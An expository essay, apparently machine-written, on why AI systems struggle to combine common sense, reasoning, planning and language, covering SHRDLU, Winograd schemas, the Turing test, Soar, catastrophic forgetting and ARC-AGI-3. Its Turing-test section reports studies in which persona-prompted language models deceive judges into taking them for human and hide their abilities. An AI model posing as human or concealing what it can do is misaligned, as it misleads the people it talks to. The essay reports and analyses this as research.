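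The list of facts also helped SHRDLU with grammar. "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" can mean that the pyramid on the block should go in the box, or that the pyramid should go on the block that is already in the box. SHRDLU first grouped the words as "the blue pyramid on the block", searched the table for such a pyramid, found none, and switched to the other reading. It resolved the ambiguity from knowledge of the situation, which Bar-Hillel had said translation programs could not do. It also recorded its actions and their purposes. When a user repeatedly asked why it had moved something, it worked back through its goals until it reached "because you asked me to".

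### Why SHRDLU's method did not extend to other subjects

SHRDLU had a complete record of the position, size, shape and colour of everything in its world. When a user typed that there had been five blocks to the left of the box, it could check the record and reply that there had been only four. Nobody has such a record for a kitchen or a town council. Winograd recognized that translating a newspaper this way would require building in all the varied knowledge that people bring to reading one.

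The definitions were another obstacle. In SHRDLU, "pick up" meant grasping and lifting when it applied to one block, but putting things away in the box when it applied to all the toys. "Contain" also had two senses, since a block is inside a box but part of a stack. Winograd dealt with such differences by making each word's definition a program that could examine the rest of the sentence and the state of the table. This was manageable with a few kinds of object, but every new subject brings new senses for old words. He also noted that when knowledge is stored as programs, changing one routine can have far-reaching effects on others that use it.

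Understanding a sentence can require working out what the speaker wants and why they are saying it, as well as knowing about the objects it mentions. Winograd gave the example of someone who says, "I dropped a bottle of Coke on the table and it broke." On its own, the sentence slightly favors the bottle as the thing that broke. If the speaker has just asked for the toolbox, "it" must be the table, because nobody mends a Coke bottle with tools. If the speaker has just asked for furniture polish, "it" must be the bottle, because the spilled drink may have damaged the table's surface and nobody polishes a broken table. SHRDLU could take a speaker's purposes into account only in a rudimentary way. It assumed, for example, that people don't ask questions they could answer from their own earlier statements.

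Schank's restaurant scripts gave programs knowledge of human affairs, but each script covered only one familiar situation. Winograd eventually left AI research, partly because of conversations with Hubert Dreyfus. In Vendelø's *An Interview with Terry A. Winograd* (2002), Winograd rejected the assumption that human intelligence is basically similar to AI researchers' symbol-processing programs.

### Winograd schemas

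Winograd's doctoral research also inspired a test. In 2010 Hector Levesque, a Canadian computer scientist, proposed testing machines on pairs of sentences modelled on one of Winograd's examples. The best-known pair begins with this sentence:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big.

In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" refers to the trophy. If "small" replaces "big", "it" refers to the suitcase. The grammar is identical, so the reader has to know that a thing doesn't fit when it is too big or its container is too small. A translator into French needs this knowledge too, because the French word for "trophy" is masculine and the word for "suitcase" is feminine, so "it" becomes *il* in the first sentence and *elle* in the second. According to *A Collection of Winograd Schemas*, Winograd made the same observation about his original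 example.

In *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern set out rules to exclude shortcuts. They rejected a pair of sentences about women who stop taking pills because they are "pregnant" or "carcinogenic", since only women can be pregnant and only pills carcinogenic. In a sentence about a racing car zooming past a school bus, they replaced the racing car with a delivery truck, because "racing car" and "fast" often occur together. The test would use one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so that a rule such as "pick the nearest noun" would be right only half the time. They suggested 50 questions. Someone guessing on all of them would get 45 or more right about twice in a billion attempts.

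"The Winograd Schema Challenge" predicted that a machine would have to work out what was going on in a sentence to do better than chance on its test. Its strongest claim was that a machine that passed was almost certainly thinking in the way people do. The paper defended only the weaker claim that such a machine would be behaving in a way that we would say shows thinking in a person. It allowed any method, but suggested that a machine would need common sense about space, time, emotions and social life, and that explicitly written knowledge was the most promising way to provide it. It also suggested that access to a huge collection of text probably would not help much.

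At first the test seemed as hard as its designers had hoped. According to the contest's page, *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, the best of six programs scored 58% on 60 questions in 2016, and the organizers awarded no prizes. Language models then improved quickly. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) gives scores of 72.5% for May 2019 and 90.1% for that November, compared with about 95% for people.

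A language model can attempt the trophy question by replacing "it" with "the trophy" and then with "the suitcase", and choosing the sentence to which it assigns the higher probability. The models that did best in 2019 had also received extra training on similar questions. For the November result, researchers used about 44,000 questions written by online workers.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had predicted this in an email to Ernest Davis in February 2011. He expected engineers to find clever techniques for the test "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever". Later critics found that simple word associations give away the answer in 37 of the 273 standard questions. For example, if a tree crashes through a roof and someone has to get "it" repaired, the roof is the obvious choice, since people often repair roofs and rarely repair trees. Yanai Elazar and colleagues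 attributed the high scores to lenient scoring, leftover clues like these, and knowledge that had leaked from the models' training text. When they corrected for these problems, the scores fell significantly.

Davis, Morgenstern and their colleagues agreed with much of this criticism in their 2022 paper. They concluded they had been wrong to assume that a machine must use common sense for a task just because people do. They also thought that any large set of short, similar questions would have the same weakness, because developers can train a system for that kind of question. A model might use the relation between size and fit to interpret a pronoun, yet fail to use it when planning how to pack a van. They suggested longer tasks with free-form answers, or having a person question the machine, although both are harder to grade.

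This is a fair judgement of the 2019 systems, which had special training for pronouns and did little else well. It applies less to current models, which can also explain why the trophy doesn't fit and suggest taking it off its base. But these abilities are better evidence that a model understands the sentence than a score of 90% on the pronouns, which a model could get without them.

### The Turing test

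In 1950, Alan Turing proposed testing machines by having a person question them. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both of which try to seem human, and then decides which is the person. Turing thought it was better to ask whether a machine could pass this test than whether machines can think. He predicted that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes of questioning.

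Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran this version of the game with 126 psychology students and 158 workers recruited online. The judges talked to both partners at once on a split screen for up to five minutes. The study included ELIZA to check that judges could recognize a weak program. Some language models received only brief instructions to convince the judge that they were human. Others also received a persona, that of an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, uses slang and usually answers in fewer than five words. The table shows how often judges took the machine for the human:

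| System | Students | Online workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

*People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reports on an earlier, simpler version in which each judge talked to only one partner. Judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time and actual humans 67% of the time. The three-way game is harder for the machine because the judge can compare it directly with a person.

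GPT-4.5 with the persona did more than pass the test, since judges picked it as the human far more often than they picked the real person. Even without the persona, it met the standard in Turing's prediction, because judges identified the human in only 64% of its games. ELIZA missed that standard by seven percentage points, which suggests that the standard was not very demanding.

The study measured whether a machine can replace a stranger in a short text conversation without the other person noticing. This matters a great deal for fraud and for any job that consists of such conversations. It is much weaker evidence about intelligence, partly because the judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They most often gave reasons of style for their choices, such as a typing error. Some judged ELIZA to be human because they thought an AI would not be so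 rude.

Jones and Bergen don't think it matters that GPT-4.5 needed the persona, since people programmed ELIZA too. That is reasonable if the question is whether the whole system passes. But the persona instructions were to write very little and not to show wide knowledge, so they helped partly by hiding what the model could do. Judges who took a partner's ignorance as a sign of humanity tended to be right. Turing had foreseen that a machine might need to hide its abilities, and suggested that it make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic. Levesque and his colleagues disliked the test because of this pretence. They thought a machine should be able to show that it is thinking without pretending to be someone else.

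Jones and Bergen also argue, unconvincingly, that superficial tricks can't fully explain the result, because the model had to seem more human than a real person each time. If judges go largely by style, a model with the right style can beat a real person who writes stiffly. Their claim that the game tests "humanlikeness" and is not a direct test of intelligence is more convincing. A much longer game with expert judges would reveal more, but it would still reward a machine for hiding any ability that people lack.

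### Whether text alone can provide meaning

Levesque and his colleagues accepted typed English as a rich enough medium for showing intelligence, and named the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad as a critic of that view. In 1990 Harnad described what he called the symbol grounding problem with the example of someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more unfamiliar symbols. A person who already speaks another language might eventually decipher the symbols, but someone learning a first language this way would never get started.

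Harnad's problem resembles Searle's Chinese room, but Harnad thought a machine could solve it. The machine would first learn to recognize some things through its senses and attach words to them. It could then learn other words from descriptions, without first sensing the things they name. A machine that could recognize horses and stripes could learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes" and identify a zebra the first time it saw one.

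Emily Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller applied a similar argument to language models in 2020. They defined meaning as the relation between a piece of language and what the speaker intends to communicate by it, and argued that a system trained only on the words cannot learn that relation. In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns of their messages, and starts answering in place of one of them. It manages small talk, but then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks what to do with some sticks. Bender and Koller argued that the octopus could not give useful advice because it has never seen a bear or a stick.

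Bender and Koller's octopus argument has failed as a prediction about behaviour. They tried the bear message on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and got nonsense, but current models give sensible advice. The octopus had only two people's messages to learn from, whereas a language model learns from much of what humanity has written, including advice about bears. Their argument about meaning survives, because someone who accepts their definition of meaning can say that the model gives useful advice without knowing what any of it is about.

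Some critics of the argument reply that a model's words can refer to things in the world because people's words do. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen made this case in 2024. They drew on the idea that someone who has heard a mathematician's name and knows nothing else about him can still use the name to refer to him, because a chain of earlier speakers connects the name to the man. Whether a language model belongs to such a chain is disputed, since it may lack the intention to use words as others do.

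Other critics argue that patterns in text carry much of the structure of the world. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They found that the model's internal numbers encoded the position of the pieces. When they altered those numbers to represent a different position, the model's predicted moves changed to match. The model had therefore learned to represent the board from the move lists alone, and it used that representation to predict moves. But an Othello position is only a pattern, while a hamburger is a physical object, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could learn what a hamburger is from text alone.

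Experiments show where training on text alone falls short. In 2025 Qihui Xu and colleagues compared how language models and people rated about 4,400 words. The models' ratings were close to people's on matters such as how pleasant a word's meaning is, further away on how strongly a word relates to sight or smell, and furthest on how much it involves moving the hands or feet. Models that had also trained on images were closer to people on the visual ratings. Harnad would have expected this, but the models differed in other ways too, so images may not account for all of the improvement.

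Robots provide a more direct test, because a robot has to connect a word with the right object. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence trained a model, π0.5, on robot movements and on images and text from the web, and had it tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were new to it. A version trained without the web material was noticeably worse at following instructions about kinds of objects that were missing from its robot training. Words and pictures had therefore helped the robot act on things it had never handled, much as in Harnad's zebra example.

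Models have failed to spot physically impossible events in videos, so adding a camera does not guarantee that a machine will understand what it records. Even success with robots would not persuade Bishop and Nasuto that machines understand, because they consider a robot's program as cut off from the world as the man in Searle's room. For human-level AI, the practical question is how much a machine can do with its words. Models trained on text can do much more than Bender and Koller expected, and their remaining weaknesses are mostly in seeing and moving, as Harnad's theory would predict.

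### Language as a route to general ability

Agüera y Arcas considers language "AGI-complete". The phrase is adapted from "AI-complete", an informal label for problems that seem to require human-level AI. A model that predicts any text well must be able to continue a proof, a recipe or a quarrel.

The main evidence against him is that people can lose language through brain damage and keep other abilities. Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson reviewed this evidence in 2024 and reported that some of these patients can still solve logic problems and work out what other people believe. Brain scans of healthy people also support this separation, since the language areas respond strongly to sentences but very little to sums or logic puzzles. Conversely, some people with serious intellectual disabilities speak fluently. Fluency is therefore poor evidence that a person can reason,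 and there is no obvious reason to think it is better evidence in a machine.

Agüera y Arcas is only partly right to answer that language models have no such clean division. Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues searched 18 models for one, with the method neuroscientists use to find language areas in the brain. They found units that responded selectively to language, and switching them off damaged the models' language far more than switching off random units did. They also found specialized units for reasoning and for social understanding in some models but not others.

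The division in people does not refute Agüera y Arcas, however, because a machine may acquire an ability in a different way from a person. Text contains the results of thought from every part of the brain, including millions of worked sums, and a model can learn from all of them. The history of the models is a better reason for doubt. GPT-4 already wrote fluent English when it failed nearly all the disguised block problems. Later models solved many of them after training that rewarded correct answers rather than more accurate prediction of text.

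## Why the abilities are hard to obtain together

GPT-4 writes fluent English but plans poorly, which is a recent case of an old difficulty. Researchers have often given a machine one ability and found that the others did not follow, or that adding a second weakened the first. There are at least five explanations, and more than one can be true. Some apply to any machine, while others apply only to those built in a particular way.

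### Each ability needs the others

Suppose someone sends an automated assistant this message: "Could you sort out dinner on Friday? Ana's coming, so remember what happened with the satay."

The first sentence is grammatically a question, but the assistant has to treat it as a request. The second doesn't mention an allergy, but the assistant can infer one because satay usually comes with peanut sauce and people rarely bring up an old meal before a guest's visit without a reason. So it needs common sense and reasoning to understand the message. It then has to plan a meal without peanuts and foresee risks that recipes don't mention, such as a knife that someone has just used for peanut butter. Whether it should use a curry paste labelled "may contain traces of nuts" depends on how ill Ana was. If the assistant doesn't know, it should plan to ask her early enough to leave time for shopping. Asking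 her and understanding her answer require language again, especially if she replies with something as indirect as "I'm easy, as long as we skip the ambulance this time."

The informal term "AI-complete" describes this mutual dependence. Fanya Montalvo coined it, and Erik Mueller used it in his 1987 dissertation on daydreaming, where he argued that solving any one problem in AI would solve all the others.

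Montalvo modelled the term on "NP-complete", which has an exact meaning in complexity theory, the mathematical study of how much computation problems require. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. A problem in NP is NP-complete if there is a proven way to translate every other problem in NP into it quickly. Two examples are whether a school can fit its exams into a given number of sessions without any pupil having two at once, and whether a salesman can visit every town on a list without travelling more than a given distance. With the right translation, a fast program for the exam problem would also solve the salesman's problem quickly.

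AI-complete problems have no such theory. Nobody has defined "arranging a dinner" precisely enough to prove anything about it, and nobody knows how to convert it into a translation problem so that a perfect translator could solve it. Roman Yampolskiy proposed a definition in 2012 that requires such conversions, but it defines AI problems as those a person could solve, and people differ in what they can solve. The term "AI-complete" is therefore an analogy, and applying it to a problem expresses a belief rather than a proven result.

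The belief that each of these abilities depends on the others has a mixed record. Machine translation used to be a standard example, but language models learned to translate well while they were still poor at planning. This is probably because some sentences are much harder to translate than others. Most need only a little knowledge of the world and no skill at planning, and only the hardest might need every ability at once. Mutual dependence therefore explains well why a machine can't become completely reliable at one task in isolation, but not why machines can't be fairly good at several.

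### Levesque and Brachman's trade-off

Levesque and Brachman (1985), in *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, showed that the more a language can express, the harder it is to draw correct conclusions from it automatically. For a rich enough language, no program can guarantee to do so. This makes it difficult to write everyday knowledge down once, in a language that all the abilities can use, which seems the natural approach if they all draw on the same knowledge.

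They compared a university database with first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and", "or" and "not". The database lists csc248 and csc373 as Computer Science courses. When someone asks how many courses the department offers, the program counts the entries and answers two. The same entries written as sentences of logic do not imply that answer, because the two codes might be different names for one course and there might be other courses that nobody has listed. The program can infer the answer just by counting because the database is built on the assumptions that different names refer to different things and that its list is complete.

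Now suppose someone adds that at least one of csc148 and csc149 is a Computer Science course, and that csc373 is the department's only odd-numbered course. Because csc149 is odd, it must belong to another department, so csc148 is a Computer Science course and the answer becomes three. Counting entries can't produce this answer. An ordinary database can't even store the first new fact, since each entry must assign a course to a specific department.

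Levesque and Brachman concluded that the expressive power of logic determines "not so much what can be said, but what can be left unsaid". Everyday knowledge is missing many details. For example, a host may know that one of the guests is a vegetarian without knowing which one, or that the sauce contained either peanuts or cashews.

Reasoning with such facts can mean checking every possibility, and 30 independent either-or facts produce 2^30 combinations, or about a billion (Brachman and Levesque, 2005). When the facts include statements about "all" and "some", a systematic search will eventually find a proof if a conclusion follows from them, but it may never end if the conclusion doesn't follow. Logicians proved in the 1930s that no program can avoid this in every case. Even small additions to a language can make inference much harder. *The Tractability of Subsumption in Frame-Based Description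 Languages* (Brachman and Levesque, 1984) describes this difficulty as "perilously sensitive" to minor changes in a simple language for describing categories.

Faster computers only delay the problem. A time limit ensures that the program stops, but Levesque and Brachman objected that "we can guarantee getting an answer, but not the one we wanted". A mathematician might let a program run for months on an open problem, but a robot checking whether it is raining can't wait that long. Levesque and Brachman therefore favoured restricting what the language could express, and accepted that different applications would need different restrictions.

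Doyle and Patil (1991), in *Two Theses of Knowledge Representation*, answered from experience with a system of this restricted kind. They found that its users kept needing concepts that the language could not express and had to invent their own ways of recording them outside the system. This brought back the slow reasoning and made each application different. Doyle and Patil also thought it was wrong to judge a system by its slowest possible case. In their view, a program should weigh the value of an answer against the effort of finding it, as a sensible person does, and should be able to store information before working out all its consequences.

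Doyle and Patil have the better argument about human-level AI, because people don't draw every conclusion that follows from what they know either. The trade-off applies to anyone who wants guaranteed answers from an expressive language, and human-level AI doesn't require a guarantee. Language models accept anything a user can write in English, so they have all the expressive power they need. They answer quickly, but with no guarantee that the answer follows from what the user told them, as Levesque and Brachman expected of a time limit.

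### Parts that do not add up

Allen Newell doubted that studying the abilities separately and joining the results later would work even for explaining people. In *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win* (Newell, 1972), he praised the experiments he had just heard about at a symposium of psychologists, but said he could not see how they would ever add up to a theory of the mind.

Newell listed 59 phenomena that psychologists were studying, such as the moon illusion, and 24 either-or questions they hoped to settle, such as nature versus nurture. The questions never seemed to get resolved. For example, people who hear different items in each ear find it easier to report all the items from one ear and then the other than to report them in pairs. Psychologists were still publishing new explanations for this eighteen years and some hundreds of papers after the original one.

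Newell blamed a missing control structure, his term for the part of a system that determines which operation comes next. A person can do the same task by several methods, so a theory that describes memory but not the choice of method can fit almost any result. One remedy he suggested was a single program that would take the instructions for many experimental tasks and perform each one. According to Mind Hacks' *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win* (2015), he spent much of his later career on this remedy.

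The result was Soar, which Newell, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom developed from the early 1980s. Soar is a cognitive architecture, a fixed set of memories and processes that stays the same whatever the task. The Soar project's stated aim is to supply the basic capabilities needed for the "complete suite of cognitive capabilities used by humans". Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, describes how it works, partly with a robot that has to pick up an object. One decision cycle goes roughly like this:

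1. **Input.** Information from the robot's sensors enters working memory, which holds the current situation and goals. The object is straight ahead and nothing is in the way.
2. **Proposal and evaluation.** All the rules that fit the situation act at once. One works out that the object is more than eight inches away, too far to pick up. Another therefore proposes moving forward. Further rules can compare the proposals or reject some of them.
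3. **Selection.** A fixed procedure looks at these preferences and chooses an action, in this case moving forward.
4. **Application.** Rules for the chosen action put a command to move forward in working memory.
5. **Output.** The command goes to the motors, and the cycle begins again.

Sometimes the rules don't settle the choice. For example, the robot may need to reach a distant room through one of two doors, with no rule that favours either. Soar treats this as an impasse and creates a temporary workspace for resolving it, where the same cycle runs again. The robot can simulate going through each door, determine which leaves it closer to its destination, and record a preference for that door. Soar then traces which facts the decision depended on and stores a new rule, a process called chunking, so the robot can choose at once the next time it is in that position.

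Soar therefore plans with its general cycle and doesn't need a separate planning module. Laird illustrates the benefit with a program that follows spoken instructions. It has to imagine the word "WOW", turn it upside down, and say when it last saw that person's sister. The program combines language, imagery and two kinds of memory to answer. It rotates the image, reads "MOM", looks up its mother's sister in its store of facts, and searches its memories for their last meeting.

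Soar is the best evidence that separate abilities can work together, because its common control structure lets them do so. But it didn't lead to human-level AI, mainly because people still had to supply most of the knowledge. Developers have used it to build more than a hundred systems, including simulated military pilots, but most of those systems did puzzles or toy tasks. Chunking is valuable because it helps an agent reach conclusions faster, but only conclusions it could already reach. An agent can't learn about satay this way if its memory and surroundings contain no information about it. Cyc had the same shortage of knowledge on a larger scale.

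A language model can now supply some of the missing knowledge. In *CogRec* (2025), a product recommendation program, Soar queries a language model when it reaches an impasse, and chunking turns the answer into a permanent rule. This combines the model's broad knowledge with Soar's memory, but a bad answer could also become permanent.

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that work on perception and movement would one day meet the traditional work on symbolic reasoning and give it the common sense it lacked. He compared this to the "golden spike" that completed the American transcontinental railway. Stevan Harnad called such expectations "hopelessly modular" in his 1990 paper on symbol grounding. He thought symbols had to develop from perception from the start, so one could not build a reasoning system separately and then simply connect its symbols to a camera.

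Events have not fully supported either Moravec or Harnad. Developers often join a network trained on images to a language model trained on text, and the combination can describe a photograph it has never seen. This is closer to what Moravec hoped for than Harnad would have expected. But they usually train the joined networks together afterwards, which changes both, and a language model is not the kind of symbolic reasoner either man had in mind. Moravec also expected common sense to come mainly from robots, but machines have so far learned most of theirs from text.

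### Learning one thing and losing another

Putting all the abilities in one network avoids the need to join parts, but training the network on a new task can damage its performance on an old one, because its abilities share the same numerical settings. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated it in 1989 with a small network that had learned to add one to a number. When they taught it to add two, it quickly forgot how to add one. A child learning to add two may confuse the two tasks for a while, but doesn't have to relearn how to add one.

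How much a model forgets when it learns a new task depends on the training method. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate examples written by someone else, whereas reinforcement learning rewards the model's own successful attempts. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on Llama and Qwen models, using tasks in instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting and taught the new task at least as well.

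Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found the same advantage and offered an explanation. There are usually many ways to solve a new task. Suppose a model could answer a question correctly in any of three styles, but already uses two of them and almost never uses the third. Reinforcement learning will mostly strengthen the first two, because those are the attempts the model makes. If supervised examples all used the third style, imitating them would change the model much more. Shenfeld and colleagues measured how far a model's answers to the new task had moved from the original model's, and found that this distance determined how much it forgot. Chen and colleagues likewise traced the benefit to training on the model's own attempts. They suggested that attempts from a slightly earlier version of the model might be enough, which would make training more efficient.

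Forgetting is also one reason developers usually stop changing a model's settings before release. An update that taught the model a company's new filing system might make it worse at something unrelated, and someone would have to test for that after every update. That risk helps explain why GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

Training for reasoning provides a test of interference in modern systems. Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, gave 23 reasoning models 420 mathematics problems with extra instructions, such as to use no commas or to finish with a particular phrase. The best model followed every instruction on only 51% of the problems. They also trained several small models themselves to see what caused this. The results for two of them were:

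| Training for reasoning | 1.5B model: followed all instructions | 1.5B model: maths score | 7B model: followed all instructions | 7B model: maths score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 1.2% | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Imitation | 7.9% | 4.2% | 7.9% | 23.1% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement | 7.9% | 12.5% | 7.6% | 32.8% |
| Reinforcement only | 9.5% | 14.6% | 10.5% | 28.4% |
| Reinforcement, with a small reward for marking off the reasoning | 11.0% | 11.2% | 14.5% | 24.8% |

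"1.5B" and "7B" give the number of adjustable settings in billions. Mathematics scores improved in every row, while instruction-following scores mostly declined. Some of the declines are tiny, such as the fall from 10.0% to 9.5%, which amounts to two problems out of 420. The larger model's fall from 16.0% to 7.6% is harder to dismiss, but its score was already low.

Fu and colleagues suspected that long reasoning puts too much text between the instruction and the answer. When they repeated the instruction at the end of the reasoning, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, followed it on 59% of problems instead of 44%, but its mathematics score fell from 70% to 64%. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) tested 15 models on more general instructions and also found that reasoning before answering can make a model less likely to follow them. This finding is about the effect of reasoning while answering, whereas the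 experiment in the table measured the effects of training.

Neither study shows that the conflict is unavoidable. *Beyond the Trade-off* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to make reasoning models considerably better at following instructions without weakening their reasoning. The simplest interpretation is that a model may lose abilities that its training doesn't reward. For example, training that rewards only correct answers to mathematics problems doesn't reward following an instruction to avoid commas.

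The evidence on factual reliability is also mixed. A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), reports that training with imitation alone or reinforcement alone tends to make a model hallucinate more, that is, state falsehoods as facts. Full training with both can reduce hallucination, though researchers still disagree about this. In *REIN* (2026), researchers at Zhejiang and Fudan universities rewarded models for saying they did not know when none of their attempts was right. Their measure of hallucination fell by 58% to 72%, and the models still attempted 86% to 91% of the questions. Their answers were also more often right, so the improvement did not come only from declining to answer.

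Reasoning can help a model recall facts even when there is nothing to work out, as with the question of where the band Oasis played its first show. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that reasoning improved Gemini 3 Pro's recall by about 20 percentage points for rare facts and 11 for well-known ones. Across the leading models, 10% to 20% of facts were accessible only with reasoning. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) gives two causes. Writing more text gives the model more computation before it answers, and mentioning related facts leads it towards the right one, much as a person might recall someone's name by thinking about where they met.

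Models don't yet make full use of reasoning when recalling facts. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), telling reasoning models to "think step-by-step" slightly improved their answers to factual questions but not to mathematics problems, presumably because their training had already taught them to reason well about mathematics. For one model the gain was only a little over one percentage point. These three studies count against the idea that reasoning and factual memory inherently conflict, but they measured the effect of reasoning while answering, so they can't show whether the training damaged anything else.

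Abilities that share one network can interfere with each other, so improving one can make another worse. The amount of interference depends on what developers reward and which examples they use, and one network may still be able to have all the abilities.

### Moravec's paradox

A different explanation is known as Moravec's paradox. Moravec observed in 1988 that computers could do well at intelligence tests and draughts much more easily than they could acquire a one-year-old's skills in seeing and moving around. If so, a machine could match an expert at one task but only a baby at another, because machines don't acquire abilities in the order people expect.

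Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made their brains extremely good at both. People do these things without effort and so underestimate their difficulty. Abstract reasoning is a recent addition that people do slowly and badly, so a machine doesn't need to be very sophisticated to compete. Deep Blue could beat Kasparov at chess but needed a person to move the pieces, and robots began to tidy kitchens they had not seen before only in 2025.

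People chose these examples because they are surprising. Nobody has checked, on a fair sample of tasks, whether those that are easy for people tend to be hard for machines. Many tasks are easily forgotten because no one calls them a paradox. Some are easy for both people and machines, such as telling whether a light is on, and others are hard for both, such as predicting next year's share prices.

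The evolutionary explanation also predicts the wrong order in some cases. Language is much more recent than vision, yet programs struggled with it for decades. Face recognition is ancient, yet computers became very good at it in the 2010s. The amount of training material explains these cases better. The internet contains enormous numbers of sentences and photographs, but hardly any records of the forces in a person's fingers as they pick up an egg. In board games and mathematics, a program can also check the results. Programmers faced a similar limit before machines learned from examples, because they could write down the rules of draughts but not the rules they used to recognize a cup.

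Moravec was right that the effort an ability takes humans is a poor guide to how hard it is to build. This matters for human-level AI because a machine that can prove a difficult theorem may not notice that a glass is about to fall off the table, although people naturally assume that anyone who can do the first can do the second. If the gap between these abilities comes mainly from a shortage of data, it may close as robots collect more, and the abilities' evolutionary history is no reason to think it permanent.

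### Sutton's case for general methods

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, rejects the approach behind much of this history, in which researchers build their own knowledge into machines. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he argued that this approach repeatedly brings quick progress and then loses to search and learning, which are simpler and use more computation. In chess, programs that searched enormous numbers of positions beat those designed around human understanding of the game. Go, speech recognition and computer vision followed a similar course. Because computation keeps getting cheaper, he thought, researchers should prefer methods that improve with more of it.

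If he is right, several of the difficulties come from trying to design the abilities by hand. Researchers divided the mind into common sense, reasoning, planning and language, worked on each, and then tried to work out how to join them. If a system learned everything from experience, researchers would not have to join its abilities because they would not have separated them in the first place.

Language models are a good test because their main training has a single objective, predicting text. OpenAI trained GPT-3 this way in 2020, and the model could translate, answer questions and do simple sums without separate training for any of these tasks. The largest version got almost every two-digit addition right, while a version with about a thirteenth as many parameters got only about half right. This strongly supports Sutton's view that the abilities depend on one another, and it fits Agüera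 y Arcas's view of language as a route to other abilities. The links that make abilities hard to build one at a time can help a machine that learns them all at once.

The single objective was not enough for reliable reasoning, however, and developers had to add reinforcement learning with automatic checking. Reinforcement learning is also a general method, which Sutton helped create, so it fits his argument. But this training needs a way to check results automatically, and more computation won't provide one for tasks such as planning a dinner party.

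Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who had attacked symbolic AI, replied to the essay within days that learning systems depend on a great deal of human design. People choose the network's structure, collect the data and decide what counts as success. Brooks was right that human work has moved to these tasks. Still, choosing what a model should learn from has proved far more productive than writing its knowledge by hand, so his point weakens Sutton's conclusion only a little.

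General learning has helped less with the remaining difficulties. Language models avoid Levesque and Brachman's trade-off by giving up guarantees, and no amount of computation will make guaranteed inference possible in a language where logicians have proved it impossible. Abilities interfere with each other because they are learned in a shared network, so Sutton's approach creates that problem as well as offering ways to reduce it. More computation also can't make up for missing records of movement, unless robots or simulations produce them.

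Sutton does not think language models are a good example of his lesson. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he objected that they learn to imitate what people write and do not keep learning from the consequences of their own actions. He expected that systems that learn continually from experience would overtake them. His criticism describes the same gap as the research on forgetting. Reinforcement learning lets a model learn from its own attempts, but usually only until its developers release it. An assistant that serves Ana the wrong curry in its first week will not learn from the mistake unless something outside the model keeps a record.

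## How well current systems combine the abilities

A test that requires several abilities at once is a better measure of human-level AI than separate tests of each ability. The best-known test of this kind is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player sees a screen of coloured squares and has to try actions to work out what they do and what counts as winning. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols, which the player discovers only by playing.

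ARC Prize, which runs the test, says a player needs four abilities. The player has to explore, because it learns little about the game without acting, and build a model that predicts what each action will do. It also has to choose a goal with few rewards as a guide, then plan how to reach it and revise the plan when something unexpected happens. A player of ARC-AGI-3 has to discover both the actions and the goal, whereas the language models that solved block problems were given a full list of actions and a stated goal.

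However, the games don't test many of the abilities usually listed for strong AI. They involve almost no language and require only very basic common sense, such as knowing that objects persist. A machine could master them all without everyday factual knowledge, such as that satay usually contains peanuts.

### Playing without instructions

ARC Prize measured how well people play by testing about 500 members of the public, who weren't selected for skill at puzzles. It paid them $115 for a 90-minute session, in which they attempted about nine games, plus $5 for each game they completed. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. This excludes people who gave up, so the baseline is probably a little better than the typical participant's performance. The score depends on both finishing and using few actions, because a machine that tries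 everything can win some games without understanding them.

In spring 2026 the leading language models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made up of games. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in late July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% at the start of September. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient, since a machine might finish a game but need far more trial and error.

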